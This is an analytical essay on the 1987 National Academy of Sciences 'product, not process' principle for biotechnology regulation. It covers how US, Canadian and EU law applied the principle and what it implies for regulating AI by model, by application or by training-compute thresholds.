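# The 1987 "Product, Not Process" Principle and the Regulation of AI by Use

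## What the 1987 paper concluded and why

"Product, not process" is the principle in biotechnology regulation that regulators should judge a genetically engineered organism by what it is and where it will live, not by the laboratory technique that made it. The source usually cited for it is a short white paper from the National Academy of Sciences, *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms into the Environment* (1987). Five biologists wrote it during a public fight over the first outdoor tests of engineered bacteria. People have since applied the principle well beyond bacteria, and some now cite it as a precedent for regulating artificial intelligence by application instead of by model.

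### The fight over releasing engineered organisms

Recombinant DNA (rDNA) is DNA that scientists make by cutting out genes and joining them in the laboratory, often across species. The National Academy of Sciences printed a diagram of the steps with the paper. A researcher takes a plasmid, which is a small loop of DNA, out of a bacterium and extracts DNA from a plant, animal or human cell. Restriction enzymes, which are proteins that cut DNA, open the loop and snip a gene out of the other DNA. The cut ends are chemically "sticky", so the gene and the open plasmid join into a new loop. This mostly removes a limit of traditional breeding, which can only cross organisms related closely enough to mate.

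Scientists were the first to raise the alarm about rDNA experiments. In 1974 a committee of the Academy called for a voluntary moratorium on them, and in February 1975 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to draft safety standards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned those standards into guidelines that sorted experiments by risk, set a level of containment for each, and prohibited releases into the environment. Many of the feared laboratory risks then turned out to be greatly overestimated or nonexistent, according to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*. In 1978 NIH relaxed its containment rules and allowed its director to grant exceptions to the ban on release.

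In September 1982, researchers at the University of California at Berkeley asked NIH to approve a field test of "ice-minus" bacteria. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein on which ice crystals form, which worsens frost damage to crops. The researchers had deleted the gene for this protein. NIH approved the test, but activist Jeremy Rifkin's group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued. In 1984 a federal court blocked the test because NIH's advisers had not adequately considered its environmental effects. An appeals court upheld that injunction the following year.

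A company called Advanced Genetic Sciences ran the first outdoor test. It applied for a permit under the federal pesticide law in July 1985, according to the approval notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In April 1987 a scientist in a protective suit sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants in Brentwood, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that the spraying took less than fifteen minutes and followed more than four years of protests, lawsuits and delays. Vandals had broken in beforehand and uprooted most of the plants. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future* recounts that a Sacramento judge had refused the day before to stop the test, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm, and that the Berkeley bacteria went into a potato field near Tulelake five days after the test.

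The ice-minus bacteria help to separate four things that people in this dispute often ran together:

- The **process** is the technique by which someone made a thing. Here it was the deletion of a gene by rDNA methods.
- The **product** is the finished thing with its properties, here a bacterium that does not seed ice. Comparable bacteria also arise in nature by random mutation, so quite different processes can end in much the same product.
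- The **intended use** is the purpose for which someone sells or deploys the product. These bacteria were for protecting crops from frost, and the EPA handled them under pesticide law.
- The **regulatory trigger** is the fact that decides whether anyone reviews the thing at all.

The trigger for review is easy to confuse with the criteria reviewers apply. Two people can agree that reviewers should consider only an organism's properties and still disagree about which organisms they should review.

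### The committee and its three conclusions

The Academy's council started the 1987 paper on its own initiative because its members saw a need to tell real problems from hypothetical ones, the National Academies later explained. Four federal agencies had turned down requests to help pay for a larger study of releases, a $585,000 project by the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, according to The Scientist's *Release Study Lacks Funding*.

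Arthur Kelman, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chaired the committee. The other members were the geneticist Wyatt Anderson, the medical microbiologist Stanley Falkow, the molecular biologist Nina Fedoroff and the ecologist Simon Levin. They reached three main conclusions:

1. There is no evidence of unique hazards, either in using rDNA techniques or in moving genes between unrelated organisms.
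2. The risks of introducing rDNA-engineered organisms are "the same in kind" as the risks of introducing unmodified organisms or organisms modified in other ways.
3. Regulators should assess the risk of an introduction by the nature of the organism and of the environment it will enter, "not on the method by which it was modified".

The second conclusion, that the risks are "the same in kind," does not establish how large they are. Unmodified organisms include the kudzu vine and the gypsy moth, which both did serious damage after people brought them to North America. The risk from an engineered organism could fall anywhere between that of hybrid corn and that of kudzu, and the third conclusion is an instruction for finding out where it falls.

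Frank Press, the Academy's president, wrote in the foreword that the paper was not meant to settle questions about specific regulations or guidelines. But the committee members complained that regulators had written stricter rules for rDNA organisms than for conventionally bred ones. They attributed this to a perception that the technique was so different that its products would behave in completely unexpected ways. They cited the Coordinated Framework, the White House's 1986 biotechnology policy.

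The slogan "product, not process" does not appear in the 1987 paper. "Intended use" appears once, in a remark that levels of containment and assessment should suit that use. Later summaries can overstate its importance. For example, the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) lists intended use among the things the 1987 paper emphasised, along with an organism's traits and its environment. Kelman's committee wrote very little about an organism's purpose, though it wrote a great deal about where the organism would go and in what numbers.

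### The argument, premise by premise

The committee first argued that rDNA methods are more precise than older breeding methods. Crossing two plants moves many genes at once, including unwanted ones, and mutation may produce many unknown changes alongside the useful one. Either way, breeders need repeated rounds of selection to remove what they don't want. With rDNA, a researcher can change or move a single known gene. The committee granted that the same methods allow transfers between almost any two organisms, and that this reach, along with the speed and precision, was what worried people.

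The conclusion also rested on experience. By 1987 hundreds of laboratories had used rDNA for more than a decade and had modified thousands of different organisms, and companies had started growing some of them in industrial fermenters. No hazard peculiar to the technique had turned up. This is good evidence that the technique does not create dangerous organisms by itself. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of releasing them outdoors, because laboratories and fermenters are designed to contain organisms, and the first authorised release had happened only a few months before the paper came out.

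The committee drew on experience with ordinary microbes to assess outdoor use. Farmers had been adding nitrogen-fixing *Rhizobium* bacteria to soil since the 1890s. Foresters had put improved root fungi into tree nurseries, and pest controllers had sprayed the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* on a large scale against gypsy moths. The committee knew of no detectable harm to the microbes already living there. But this record applies to engineered microbes only if they behave like ordinary ones, so the argument depends heavily on the next premise.

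The committee's premise was that an engineered organism behaves like its parent plus the added trait. It reported that researchers had made many thousands of gene transfers between distant species and that the resulting organisms had the predicted properties. The occasional surprises had left the organism less able to survive. The gene's origin did not seem to matter either, since nobody had evidence that a gene makes a harmless organism hazardous merely because it came from an unrelated species. Such transfers also happen in nature. The crown gall bacterium inserts some of its genes into plant cells, which then make compounds that the bacterium uses as food.

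The committee thought it very unlikely that one added gene could accidentally turn a crop into a weed or a harmless microbe into a pathogen, because weediness and pathogenicity each depend on many traits. One published description of the ideal weed lists 12 traits, most of which depend on many genes. A successful pathogen has to attach to its host's cells, resist the host's defences, damage tissue, spread to new hosts and survive in between. Most ordinary *E. coli* strains do not become pathogens even when given a plasmid with the gene for an intestinal toxin, because they lack the other necessary traits. Crops are especially unlikely to become weeds. Corn can no longer scatter its own seed, and modern hybrids depend completely on people.

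The last premise is that the right comparison for an engineered organism depends on where it came from and where it is released. Critics often compared engineered organisms to invasive species such as the starling. The committee answered that most disasters with invasive species began when an organism moved from one environment to another, whereas many of the proposed farm uses would return a modified organism to its original environment or a similar one. For those cases, the long record of plant breeding is a better guide. The committee accepted the comparison with invasive species for engineered organisms that come from a quite different environment.

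### Risk factors and caveats

The committee rejected the technique as a measure of risk, so it proposed sorting introductions into risk categories by five other considerations: the biological function that the engineering changes or adds, the environment the organism came from, the organism's own ecological characteristics, the environment that will receive it, and the scale and frequency of release. Under this scheme, an engineered corn plant in a farm field raises little concern. A plant that disperses widely or has weedy relatives deserves a closer look, and a release into an unmanaged ecosystem requires reviewers to study the community already living there, because some communities are easier to invade than others. The committee gave no weights or cut-offs, so reviewers can't yet use the five considerations alone to assign an introduction to a category.

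The reassuring premises also have limits, several of which the committee noted. The argument that an organism needs many genes to become harmful fails for organisms that already have most of them. A small genetic change can make a harmless strain of a pathogen virulent, and a single-gene change in the black stem rust fungus can alter which wheat varieties it attacks. The committee also urged care with herbicide resistance in crops that can cross with wild or weedy relatives, and with engineering weeds themselves. Genes on mobile pieces of DNA can spread widely among unrelated bacteria when something selects for them, as antibiotic resistance genes have.

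Because rDNA methods are efficient, people may release modified organisms more often, and the committee wanted regulators to consider the cumulative probability of harm over many releases. A risk that is negligible for one field test may not be negligible over ten thousand. So even by the committee's own account, the technique can affect total risk through the number of products it makes possible.

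The committee also rejected an argument that would have helped its case, that evolution must already have tried every genetic combination and engineers could therefore produce nothing new. It replied that probably only a small fraction of combinations had ever arisen, mostly in environments that did not favour them, and that rDNA would quite likely give organisms traits that were new to them. This seems to conflict with another passage, where the committee denied that an rDNA-modified organism is "novel" and likened it to a breeder's new variety of flower. The two passages are consistent if the organism is familiar and only the trait is new. Ecologists were more concerned than the committee about how much a new trait could change an organism's place in the wild.

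### The ecologists' version

Two years later the Ecological Society of America published its own report, *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Tiedje, Colwell and colleagues, 1989). They agreed that regulators should evaluate organisms by their biological properties and not by the techniques used to produce them. But they drew a different practical lesson, that products of molecular and cellular techniques may often deserve more scrutiny than products of traditional ones, because many novel combinations of properties can only be achieved with the newer techniques. On this view, the technique itself causes no harm but is a decent indicator of novelty, which is a reason for closer scrutiny.

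Tiedje and colleagues also weakened several of the 1987 premises:

- Precision in the genes does not guarantee that anyone can predict every ecologically important trait in the environment where the organism will live.
- An organism that is slightly less fit than its parent may still take many generations to die out, and natural selection after release will tend to make it fitter by trimming the cost of the new trait.
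- Gene transfer among microbes in nature is too common to ignore. It is also too rare to show that nature constantly crosses the same barriers as biotechnology.
- An organism engineered to thrive in a new habitat or season is in effect an introduced species, even if its parent is native.

The last point seriously weakens the premise about place. If a plant is engineered to grow where or when it could not grow before, it is not going back to its old environment in the sense that matters. However, the ecologists shared the committee's calm about soil microbes, since other species can often do the same job as a displaced one.

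They declined to recommend a complete exemption for any organism or trait, and offered preliminary criteria for increasing or reducing oversight case by case. The society's next report, *Genetically Engineered Organisms and the Environment* (Snow, Andow and colleagues, 2005), reaffirmed the focus on the product and added that some engineered organisms have novel characteristics that call for greater scrutiny than traditionally bred organisms.

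I think the ecologists had the better of this exchange on the narrow point.

### How the National Research Council adopted the principle

The National Research Council eventually did the larger study it had wanted, after a coordinating committee of five federal agencies asked for one in late 1988. The resulting report, *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989), covered only field tests of plants and microorganisms. It left out animals, large-scale commercial planting, effects on human health, and most questions of regulatory policy.

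The National Research Council panel explicitly adopted the 1987 principle and restated it in the terms that became standard, calling the organism the "product" and the method the "process". It found "no conceptual distinction" between genetic modification by classical and by molecular methods, though it conceded that molecular methods can generate a wider range of traits. The panel thought that information about the process helps reviewers understand a product, but is not a useful criterion for deciding how much oversight the product needs. This went further than Kelman's committee, which had written about how to assess risk and left the amount of oversight to its proposed categories.

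The National Research Council panel suggested judging an introduction by three questions instead of by the process. Are we familiar with the organism and the environment? Can we confine or control the organism? What would probably happen if it, or its new trait, persisted or spread? An introduction that closely resembles earlier ones with negligible risk can go ahead under established practice. An unfamiliar one needs satisfactory answers to the other two questions. The panel warned that "familiar does not necessarily mean safe", only that people know enough to judge the risk. Fewer microbes than plants would count as familiar, because people had less experience releasing microbes on purpose.

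The panel accepted classically bred plants as a group. A single breeder of corn or wheat may put 50,000 new genotypes into the field each year, by the National Academies' estimate, and American breeders had made hundreds of millions of such introductions without an unmanageable problem. This record is strong, but the panel had defined the group by how breeders made the plants, so it was still classifying them partly by process, even though it cited experience. The report's historical appendix raised the opposite concern, that oversight based strictly on the product might extend to organisms made with older techniques, or to unmodified organisms, despite their long history of safe use.

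Robert Burris, the biochemist who chaired the panel, told reporters that decisions should depend on the characteristics of the organism rather than the techniques used to create it. Rifkin called the report "irresponsible public policy" and accused the panel of acting from "politics, not science", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*. By then, federal agencies had issued about 80 permits for field tests.

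Neither the 1987 committee nor the 1989 panel fully worked out what should trigger a review. A later committee did, in the National Research Council's *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002). It agreed that the process used to create an organism should play no part in assessing its risk, and it denied that science could justify exempting every conventionally bred crop. It still defended genetic engineering as a trigger for review, because nobody can tell in advance which new crops will cause trouble. It compared this to airport inspectors, who may quarantine the clothes of passengers who have visited a farm. Most of these passengers carry nothing harmful, but on average they are more likely to than other passengers, and it is easy to ask about a farm visit. Similarly, the committee wanted every engineered crop to get a brief review, with closer study of the few that raise concerns.

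## How biotechnology law applied the principle

The United States had settled how to regulate biotechnology a year before Kelman's committee wrote its paper. President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework in June 1986, and the White House (1986) said it would balance concerns for health and the environment with helping American companies compete. The policy created no new statute, whereas Australia later passed a separate gene technology law. Officials had concluded that existing health and safety laws would mostly be enough, with some extra requirements for certain microbes. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) says that existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. Officials also thought a single statute would be unworkable, because genetic engineering would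 produce foods, drugs, pesticides and industrial microbes, which different agencies already regulated.

So officials divided products among the agencies largely by intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took foods, drugs and medical devices. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants, animals and veterinary biologics such as vaccines, mostly through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The EPA took microbial pesticides and many other microbes that companies might release outdoors. Each agency would review engineered products in essentially the same way as products made by older techniques.

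Use determines which agency reviews a product and under which law. Kelman's committee proposed a different test, based on the organism's properties and the environment it would enter. An organism's properties stay the same whatever it is sold for. If a company engineered a soil bacterium with DNA from a disease-causing species in the same genus, for example, the 1986 scheme would send the same bacterium to APHIS if it was meant for farming and to the EPA if it wasn't. Use does give some information about risk, since a pesticide is spread on open fields and a drug is usually made in a closed tank, but it is an indirect measure of what the committee cared about.

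Official accounts still mix up the two ideas. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a January 2026 staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, says the Framework tells agencies to regulate products by intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the central principle as regulation by a product's characteristics and potential risks. Both contrast the principle with regulation by process, which is probably why the difference between the two accounts gets so little attention.

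### How process came back as a trigger

Kelman's committee reasonably objected to the Framework's stricter rules for rDNA organisms. The EPA had proposed an explicitly process-based approach to microbes in 1984 and abandoned it in 1986, but the replacement categories still depended partly on technique.

The two categories were pathogens, including microbes containing DNA from a pathogen, and "intergeneric" organisms, which are deliberately formed by combining genetic material from different genera (a genus is the rank above a species). Officials excluded organisms whose only foreign DNA was well-characterised regulatory sequence that codes for no protein. A company had to notify the EPA before manufacturing an intergeneric microbe, while a harmless microbe that nobody had engineered needed only an informational report. The EPA made this binding in April 1997 with its rule *Microbial Products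 of Biotechnology*, which treats intergeneric microbes as new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

The word "deliberately" makes the intergeneric category partly a test of process. Bacteria sometimes exchange genes across genera in nature, and a microbe that arose that way would not count as intergeneric even if its DNA were identical. Officials saw this problem in 1986 and asked for comments on whether to exempt combinations of organisms known to exchange DNA naturally. The category also fits badly with the 1987 paper's conclusion that moving genes between unrelated organisms creates no unique hazard. However, officials did not claim that every intergeneric microbe was dangerous, only that microbes outside the two categories were unlikely to be more hazardous than their unmodified hosts, which is a reason to spend less time on them.

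USDA reached a similar result by a different method. Its main biotechnology regulations, known as Part 340, date from 1987. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), they cover a genetically engineered organism if a plant pest donated the DNA, received it or carried it in, or if APHIS has reason to believe the organism is itself a plant pest, meaning something that can injure plants or make them sick.

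This trigger is a poor guide to risk. Plant scientists often use the crown gall bacterium to carry new genes into crops. The bacterium is a plant pest, so a harmless crop can fall under Part 340 because of how its new genes were delivered. An engineered plant with a more worrying trait can fall outside the rules if its makers used no plant pest and APHIS has no reason to think the plant is one.

Once a plant is regulated, USDA applies criteria based on the product. Developers need a permit, or in some cases only a notification, to move the plant or grow it outdoors. To have it deregulated, they must petition APHIS and show that it poses no plant-pest risk. APHIS compares it with a similar unmodified plant and must deregulate it if the comparison shows it is not a plant pest. USDA can therefore truthfully say that it judges products, although how a plant was made determines whether it is regulated.

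### One herbicide tolerance in three legal systems

Canada and the European Union chose different triggers for regulation, and one crop trait shows how much the choice matters. The seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred developed canola that tolerates imidazolinones, a family of weedkillers. Its breeders soaked microspores (immature pollen cells) in a chemical that causes mutations, regrew plants from them, and selected the tolerant ones. According to the Government of Canada's *Novel food information*, the tolerance comes from a change to one DNA base in the gene for an enzyme called ALS. The change stops the weedkiller from binding to the enzyme, which otherwise works normally.

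Suppose two rivals want canola with the same tolerance. One uses rDNA methods and the crown gall bacterium to insert a tolerant version of the ALS gene from an unrelated plant. The other uses gene editing to change the same single base in canola's own gene, and gets a plant whose ALS gene is identical to Pioneer's.

| Legal system | Chemical mutation | rDNA insertion | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
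| Canada | Review if the trait is novel | Review if the trait is novel | Review if the trait is novel |
| United States (Part 340) | No review | Review, because a plant pest carried the gene | Review only if there is a plant-pest link |
| EU until July 2028 | Exempt | Full GMO authorisation | Full GMO authorisation |
| EU from July 2028 | Exempt | Full GMO authorisation | Authorisation, because the trait is herbicide tolerance |

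The Canadian Food Inspection Agency regulates plants by the traits they express, and a trait can count as novel whether it came from conventional breeding, mutation or rDNA. It therefore reviewed Pioneer's mutation-bred canola lines for their potential as plant pests, their effects on other species and biodiversity, and their nutritional value as livestock feed. In the United States, the same lines fall outside Part 340 because mutation breeding does not meet the legal definition of genetic engineering.

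In the EU, genetic modification triggers regulation. The EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempts older ways of causing mutations, such as treating cells with chemicals. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption does not cover mutation techniques that appeared or were mostly developed after 2001. The GMO rules therefore apply to the gene-edited canola but not to the chemically mutated canola with the same base change.

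In June 2026 the EU partly changed course by adopting the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*. It exempts "category 1" plants, which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, from most GMO rules. An edited plant can qualify if each substitution or insertion is no longer than 20 DNA bases, with no more than three changes in any protein-coding sequence and 20 per copy of the genome. Deletions can be any length. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028.

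A one-base change meets those limits, but the edited canola still does not qualify for category 1 because the law excludes herbicide-tolerant plants. The legislators say that careless use of such crops can produce resistant weeds and increase spraying, "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good product-based reason for monitoring herbicide-tolerant crops, but it applies equally to Pioneer's canola, which the law leaves exempt.

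Of the three systems, only Canada's treats the three canolas alike. Its drawbacks are that regulators have to decide what counts as a novel trait and that conventional breeders can face review. Europe's approach is difficult in practice because no laboratory test can tell apart plants with identical DNA, so inspectors have to rely on what developers disclose about their methods.

The rules for category 1 also depend partly on process. Regulators compare the finished plant with what other processes could have made, and only plants made by certain techniques are eligible. Organic farmers can't use category 1 plants, even those with ordinary properties.

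### Review everything or nothing?

The main objection to the principle is that it gives regulators no workable way to choose what to review. Fred Gould, who chaired the 2002 committee that defended genetic engineering as a trigger for regulatory review, made this argument in The Scientist with the policy scholar Jennifer Kuzma. They were replying to Henry Miller, a former FDA official who had attacked two National Research Council reports for singling out rDNA plants. Gould and Kuzma argued that if only the product matters, regulators must, to be consistent, "regulate all plant varieties or regulate none".

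The dilemma arises because, as the 2002 committee pointed out, nobody can tell in advance which new crops will cause harm. If the process doesn't matter, regulators have as much reason to review a new, conventionally bred corn variety as an engineered one. Reviewing every variety would overwhelm any agency, and reviewing none would miss the few harmful ones.

Gregory Conko, a policy analyst who often wrote with Miller, offered a third option in *The NAS and Science*. He argued that regulators could apply heightened scrutiny only to plants with unfamiliar or high-risk traits, regardless of how the plants were made. He pointed out that the National Research Council's 1989 report had already suggested ways of sorting plants into risk categories. Miller favoured the same kind of trigger for scrutiny.

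The two sides disagreed less about the science than the tone of the exchange suggests. In *The Academy Responds*, Gould noted that the 2002 committee had examined the assumption that risk depends on how many genes change and how distantly related their source is, and had found no support for it. The two sides still disagreed about how to choose plants for review when the technique doesn't determine the risk.

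Conko's reply refutes the strict version of the dilemma, and Canada shows that a government can run a system in which developers report unfamiliar traits. The system works best for traits that developers add on purpose, such as herbicide tolerance, because they know about those traits and usually advertise them. It works less well for accidental changes, because a breeder who doesn't know that a new potato contains more of a natural toxin can't report it.

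In a 2022 Science paper, *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, Gould and co-authors proposed a way to fill this gap. They suggested comparing the DNA and chemical make-up of each new variety, engineered or not, with those of varieties already in use. A variety would need no safety testing if it had no meaningful differences, or if regulators understood its differences and did not expect them to cause harm. Testing would concentrate on differences that might be harmful or that nobody could interpret.

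This in effect accepts the "regulate all" side of the dilemma and tries to make the initial review inexpensive. Whether it would be inexpensive enough depends on the cost of the measurements and on how many harmless differences they find. Plants of the same crop already vary a lot, and a measured difference is evidence of risk only if someone can connect it to an effect on health or the environment.

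Kuzma argued in *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering*, a 2016 article in Nature, that the contrast between product and process hides value judgments, because people on each side present their preferred system as simply what science requires. Scientists can estimate the chance that a crop will produce resistant weeds, but their estimates don't determine how high a chance is acceptable or whether the risk matters more than the benefit to farmers.

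The EU's 2026 law supports Kuzma's point. To explain why herbicide-tolerant plants can't enter category 1, legislators cited both biological risks and the EU's targets for reducing pesticide use, which are political goals. Conko's list of high-risk traits would also require political choices. The 1987 paper can still be right about how to assess an organism's risk, but governments need more than that conclusion to decide which risks deserve a review.

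### USDA's attempt to change its trigger

In May 2020, USDA tried to bring Part 340 closer to the 1987 principle with a rule called SECURE. The rule exempted engineered plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, if they were unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk. Other plants went through a new screening, and APHIS regulated them further only if it found a plausible plant-pest risk. USDA reported that certain reviews under the new process averaged about 41 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics objected that most engineered plants would escape oversight and that developers could decide for themselves whether their plants were exempt.

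On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California vacated the rule. It held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. The decision was about how APHIS had issued the rule, so it doesn't settle whether product or process is the better trigger. But it restored the pre-2020 regulations, including the old plant-pest trigger.

In May 2026, USDA reopened the question of whether APHIS should keep distinguishing engineered plants and microbes from conventional ones. It announced that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks in the engineered ones, and it asked for the public's views. It also asked whether it could regulate modified organisms under Part 330, its general regulations for plant pests. Under that approach, genetic engineering could cease to be any part of what triggers regulation.

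The Weed Science Society of America urged APHIS to keep Part 340 in a comment titled *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). It opposed any move to Part 330 until the APHIS staff who run the Part 330 regulations had their own transparent, science-based framework. The old procedure continues for now. Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, APHIS announced it had received another petition to free an engineered corn from regulation.

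### Which delays came from process triggers?

Critics of American biotechnology regulation often blame process triggers for slow approvals. NSCEB staff list these triggers and unclear jurisdiction as separate problems. The two have different remedies, since a government could abolish every process trigger and still leave a developer unsure which agency is in charge.

The Commission's best-known example is an engineered mosquito that produces only non-biting male offspring, which developers want to release to reduce disease. The Commission's documents give different figures for the regulatory delay. In April 2025, NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* reported that agencies had sent the developers of such mosquitoes from one agency to another for nearly ten years. The text of the January 2026 staff paper gives a delay of over ten years, while its timeline shows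 15 years without approval.

The figures probably measure different things. The 15 years run from 2010, when USDA received an application for field trials, and include the trials, which the EPA oversaw from 2021 to 2024. The lower figures seem to refer to the time spent moving between agencies. USDA handed the mosquito to the FDA in 2011, and by 2018 the application was with the EPA. Brazil took nine years, from 2011 to 2020. The 2025 report also calls the insects "gene-drive" mosquitoes, which means they carry genes designed to spread through a wild population, but the mosquito in the 2026 timeline appears to be a different kind.

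Most of this delay seems to come from dividing products by use. The same mosquito could count as an animal drug under FDA law, a pesticide under EPA law, or a matter of plant and animal health for USDA. Basing regulation on the product instead of the process would not have settled which category applied. But process did play some part. NSCEB found that similar mosquitoes modified without biotechnology went to the EPA and were approved in five years.

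Process triggers are a more likely cause of delay for products that closely resemble familiar ones. American regulators have approved apples and potatoes engineered not to brown, but NSCEB expects that a non-browning avocado or pear would face the same lengthy review, partly because of the trigger and partly because agencies can't use earlier decisions to speed up later ones.

Staffing is a separate constraint. Experts told the Commission that the FDA had only nine employees working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes, and that the EPA had six reviewing applications for certain engineered microbes. APHIS received an average of 4.5 review requests a year between 1992 and 2022, then 43 in 2023. The 2020 rule may explain some of that increase, since an easier review would attract developers who had avoided the old one.

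NSCEB's success story is the Rainbow papaya, engineered to resist a virus that was destroying Hawaiian farms. All three agencies reviewed it in about two years. The whole path from the first field-trial application to approval took six years, which is the fairer comparison with the mosquito's 15. NSCEB wants faster approvals and chose both cases, so they can't establish how long a typical product takes. But the papaya shows that three agencies can review an engineered product without a decade of delay when each knows which part of the review it is responsible for.

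## What counts as product and process in AI

In biotechnology the product is the organism, so it is easy to identify. In AI the product could be the trained model or the application that a company builds on it. The 1987 principle leads to quite different rules depending on which one counts as the product.

### Two ways to carry the principle over

Under one reading, which can be called the application reading, AI is the technique and each application is a product. A hiring tool and a medical diagnosis program are then as different as a pesticide and a vaccine, even if both run on the same model. This reading favours use-based regulation. Employment regulators would check the hiring tool for discrimination, and medical regulators would check the diagnoses for accuracy.

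*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for regulating AI by use. A general-purpose model that drafts legal documents may invent facts or expose a client's secrets. The same model may introduce security flaws when it writes software and produce unsuitable material when it writes children's stories. These uses share no single harm, so a rule for the model as a whole can target little except technical properties such as its size and training computation. Wang and colleagues consider those poor proxies for harm, and expect the resulting rules to be broad but shallow.

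If the model is treated as the product, training corresponds to the technique, the model to the organism, and deployment to the environment. This reading favours testing what each model can do and how it behaves in the setting where it will run.

The application reading rules out requiring a special licence for a model merely because it is powerful AI. Taken strictly, it also excludes special rules for AI applications. If a language model and a hand-written scoring formula reject the same job applicants, the same law should cover both, because a law that covers only the language model is triggered by the process.

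The model reading rules out treating two models differently because of how their developers trained them if the models have the same abilities and tendencies and are used in the same setting. It also rules out approving a model based only on its declared purpose. It still allows many rules about models.

Reading "product" as the model is closer to the 1987 paper, because recombinant DNA methods stay in the laboratory when the organism leaves, whereas a trained model is part of every deployed application and produces its output. Reading "product" as the application is closer to the Coordinated Framework, which divided products by intended use. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that this second reading leaves a gap, since product rules do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

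Treating the model as the organism requires deciding what counts as part of it. Under EU law, a model is one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). A filter that blocks hacking requests could count as part of the organism or part of its environment. The simplest approach is to count the trained model as the organism and place filters and tools in the environment, because a company can change them without retraining the model.

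### One model in two settings

Suppose a company licenses one general-purpose model for two jobs. As a shop assistant, the model answers customers' questions and looks up their orders. As a network agent, it runs commands on a firm's computers for hours at a time to find and repair security faults. The five risk factors from the National Academy of Sciences paper translate roughly like this:

| 1987 factor | Shop assistant | Network agent | Changes with the use? |
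|---|---|---|---|
| Function changed or added | Skills from training, including programming | The same skills | No |
| Source environment | The data, tasks and tests the developer used | The same | No |
| The organism's own characteristics | Tendencies such as persistence and honesty | The same tendencies | No |
| Receiving environment | A chat window, a catalogue and order records | Many computers, passwords, perhaps the internet | Yes |
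| Scale and frequency | Millions of short conversations | Fewer but much longer runs | Yes |

A reviewer who looked only at the shop assistant would have little reason to test whether the model can break into computers. That might be fine while the chat window gives the model no access to other systems. But the shop's programmers could connect new tools and turn the assistant into an agent in an afternoon, whereas a farmer cannot change corn in a comparable way. Each new deployment therefore needs to take account of existing findings about the model, and someone has to assess the setting and scale again each time.

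Both columns have the same source environment, but its distance from the destination differs. That distance mattered to Kelman's committee because the choice between plant breeding and invasive species as the better comparison depended on it. Answering questions about refunds is probably closer to a chat model's training and testing than a ten-hour run on an unfamiliar network is.

Scale doesn't always make the agent the bigger worry. If the assistant misstates refund rights in one conversation out of 1,000, it will mislead about 1,000 customers over a million conversations. A study for the European Commission's research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, similarly treats a model's biases as a systemic risk that arises when many people use the model. If one in 10,000 of the agent's runs ends in a serious break-in, the chance of at least one break-in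 over 5,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

### Training compute as a trigger

A compute threshold applies a rule to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is part of how the developer made the model, so the threshold is a process trigger if the model is the product. The threshold resembles USDA's test of whether a plant pest carried a gene into a crop.

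Imagine two models, A and B, that behave the same and score the same on every test of ability. Training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations for A but only 5 × 10²⁴ for B, because B's developer had better data and methods. The presumption covers A but not B, much as EU law treats canola plants differently even when they have the same DNA change. A fourfold difference in efficiency is realistic. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They found large differences in efficiency even between models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date. Models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

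Defenders of thresholds can reply that nobody can test a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment. It estimates that developers know whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Crossing the threshold then leads to an evaluation, which can look at the product. The airport inspectors' question about farm visits in the National Research Council's 2002 report follows the same logic.

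How well a compute threshold works as a filter depends on how closely compute tracks capability. Among the most capable models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation. A threshold should therefore identify the leading models fairly well but rank the rest poorly. Erben and colleagues recommend using one to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. They also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of later training stages and extra computation when a model answers. Compute also predicts average scores much better than it predicts any single ability, which makes it less useful to a regulator worried about a particular one.

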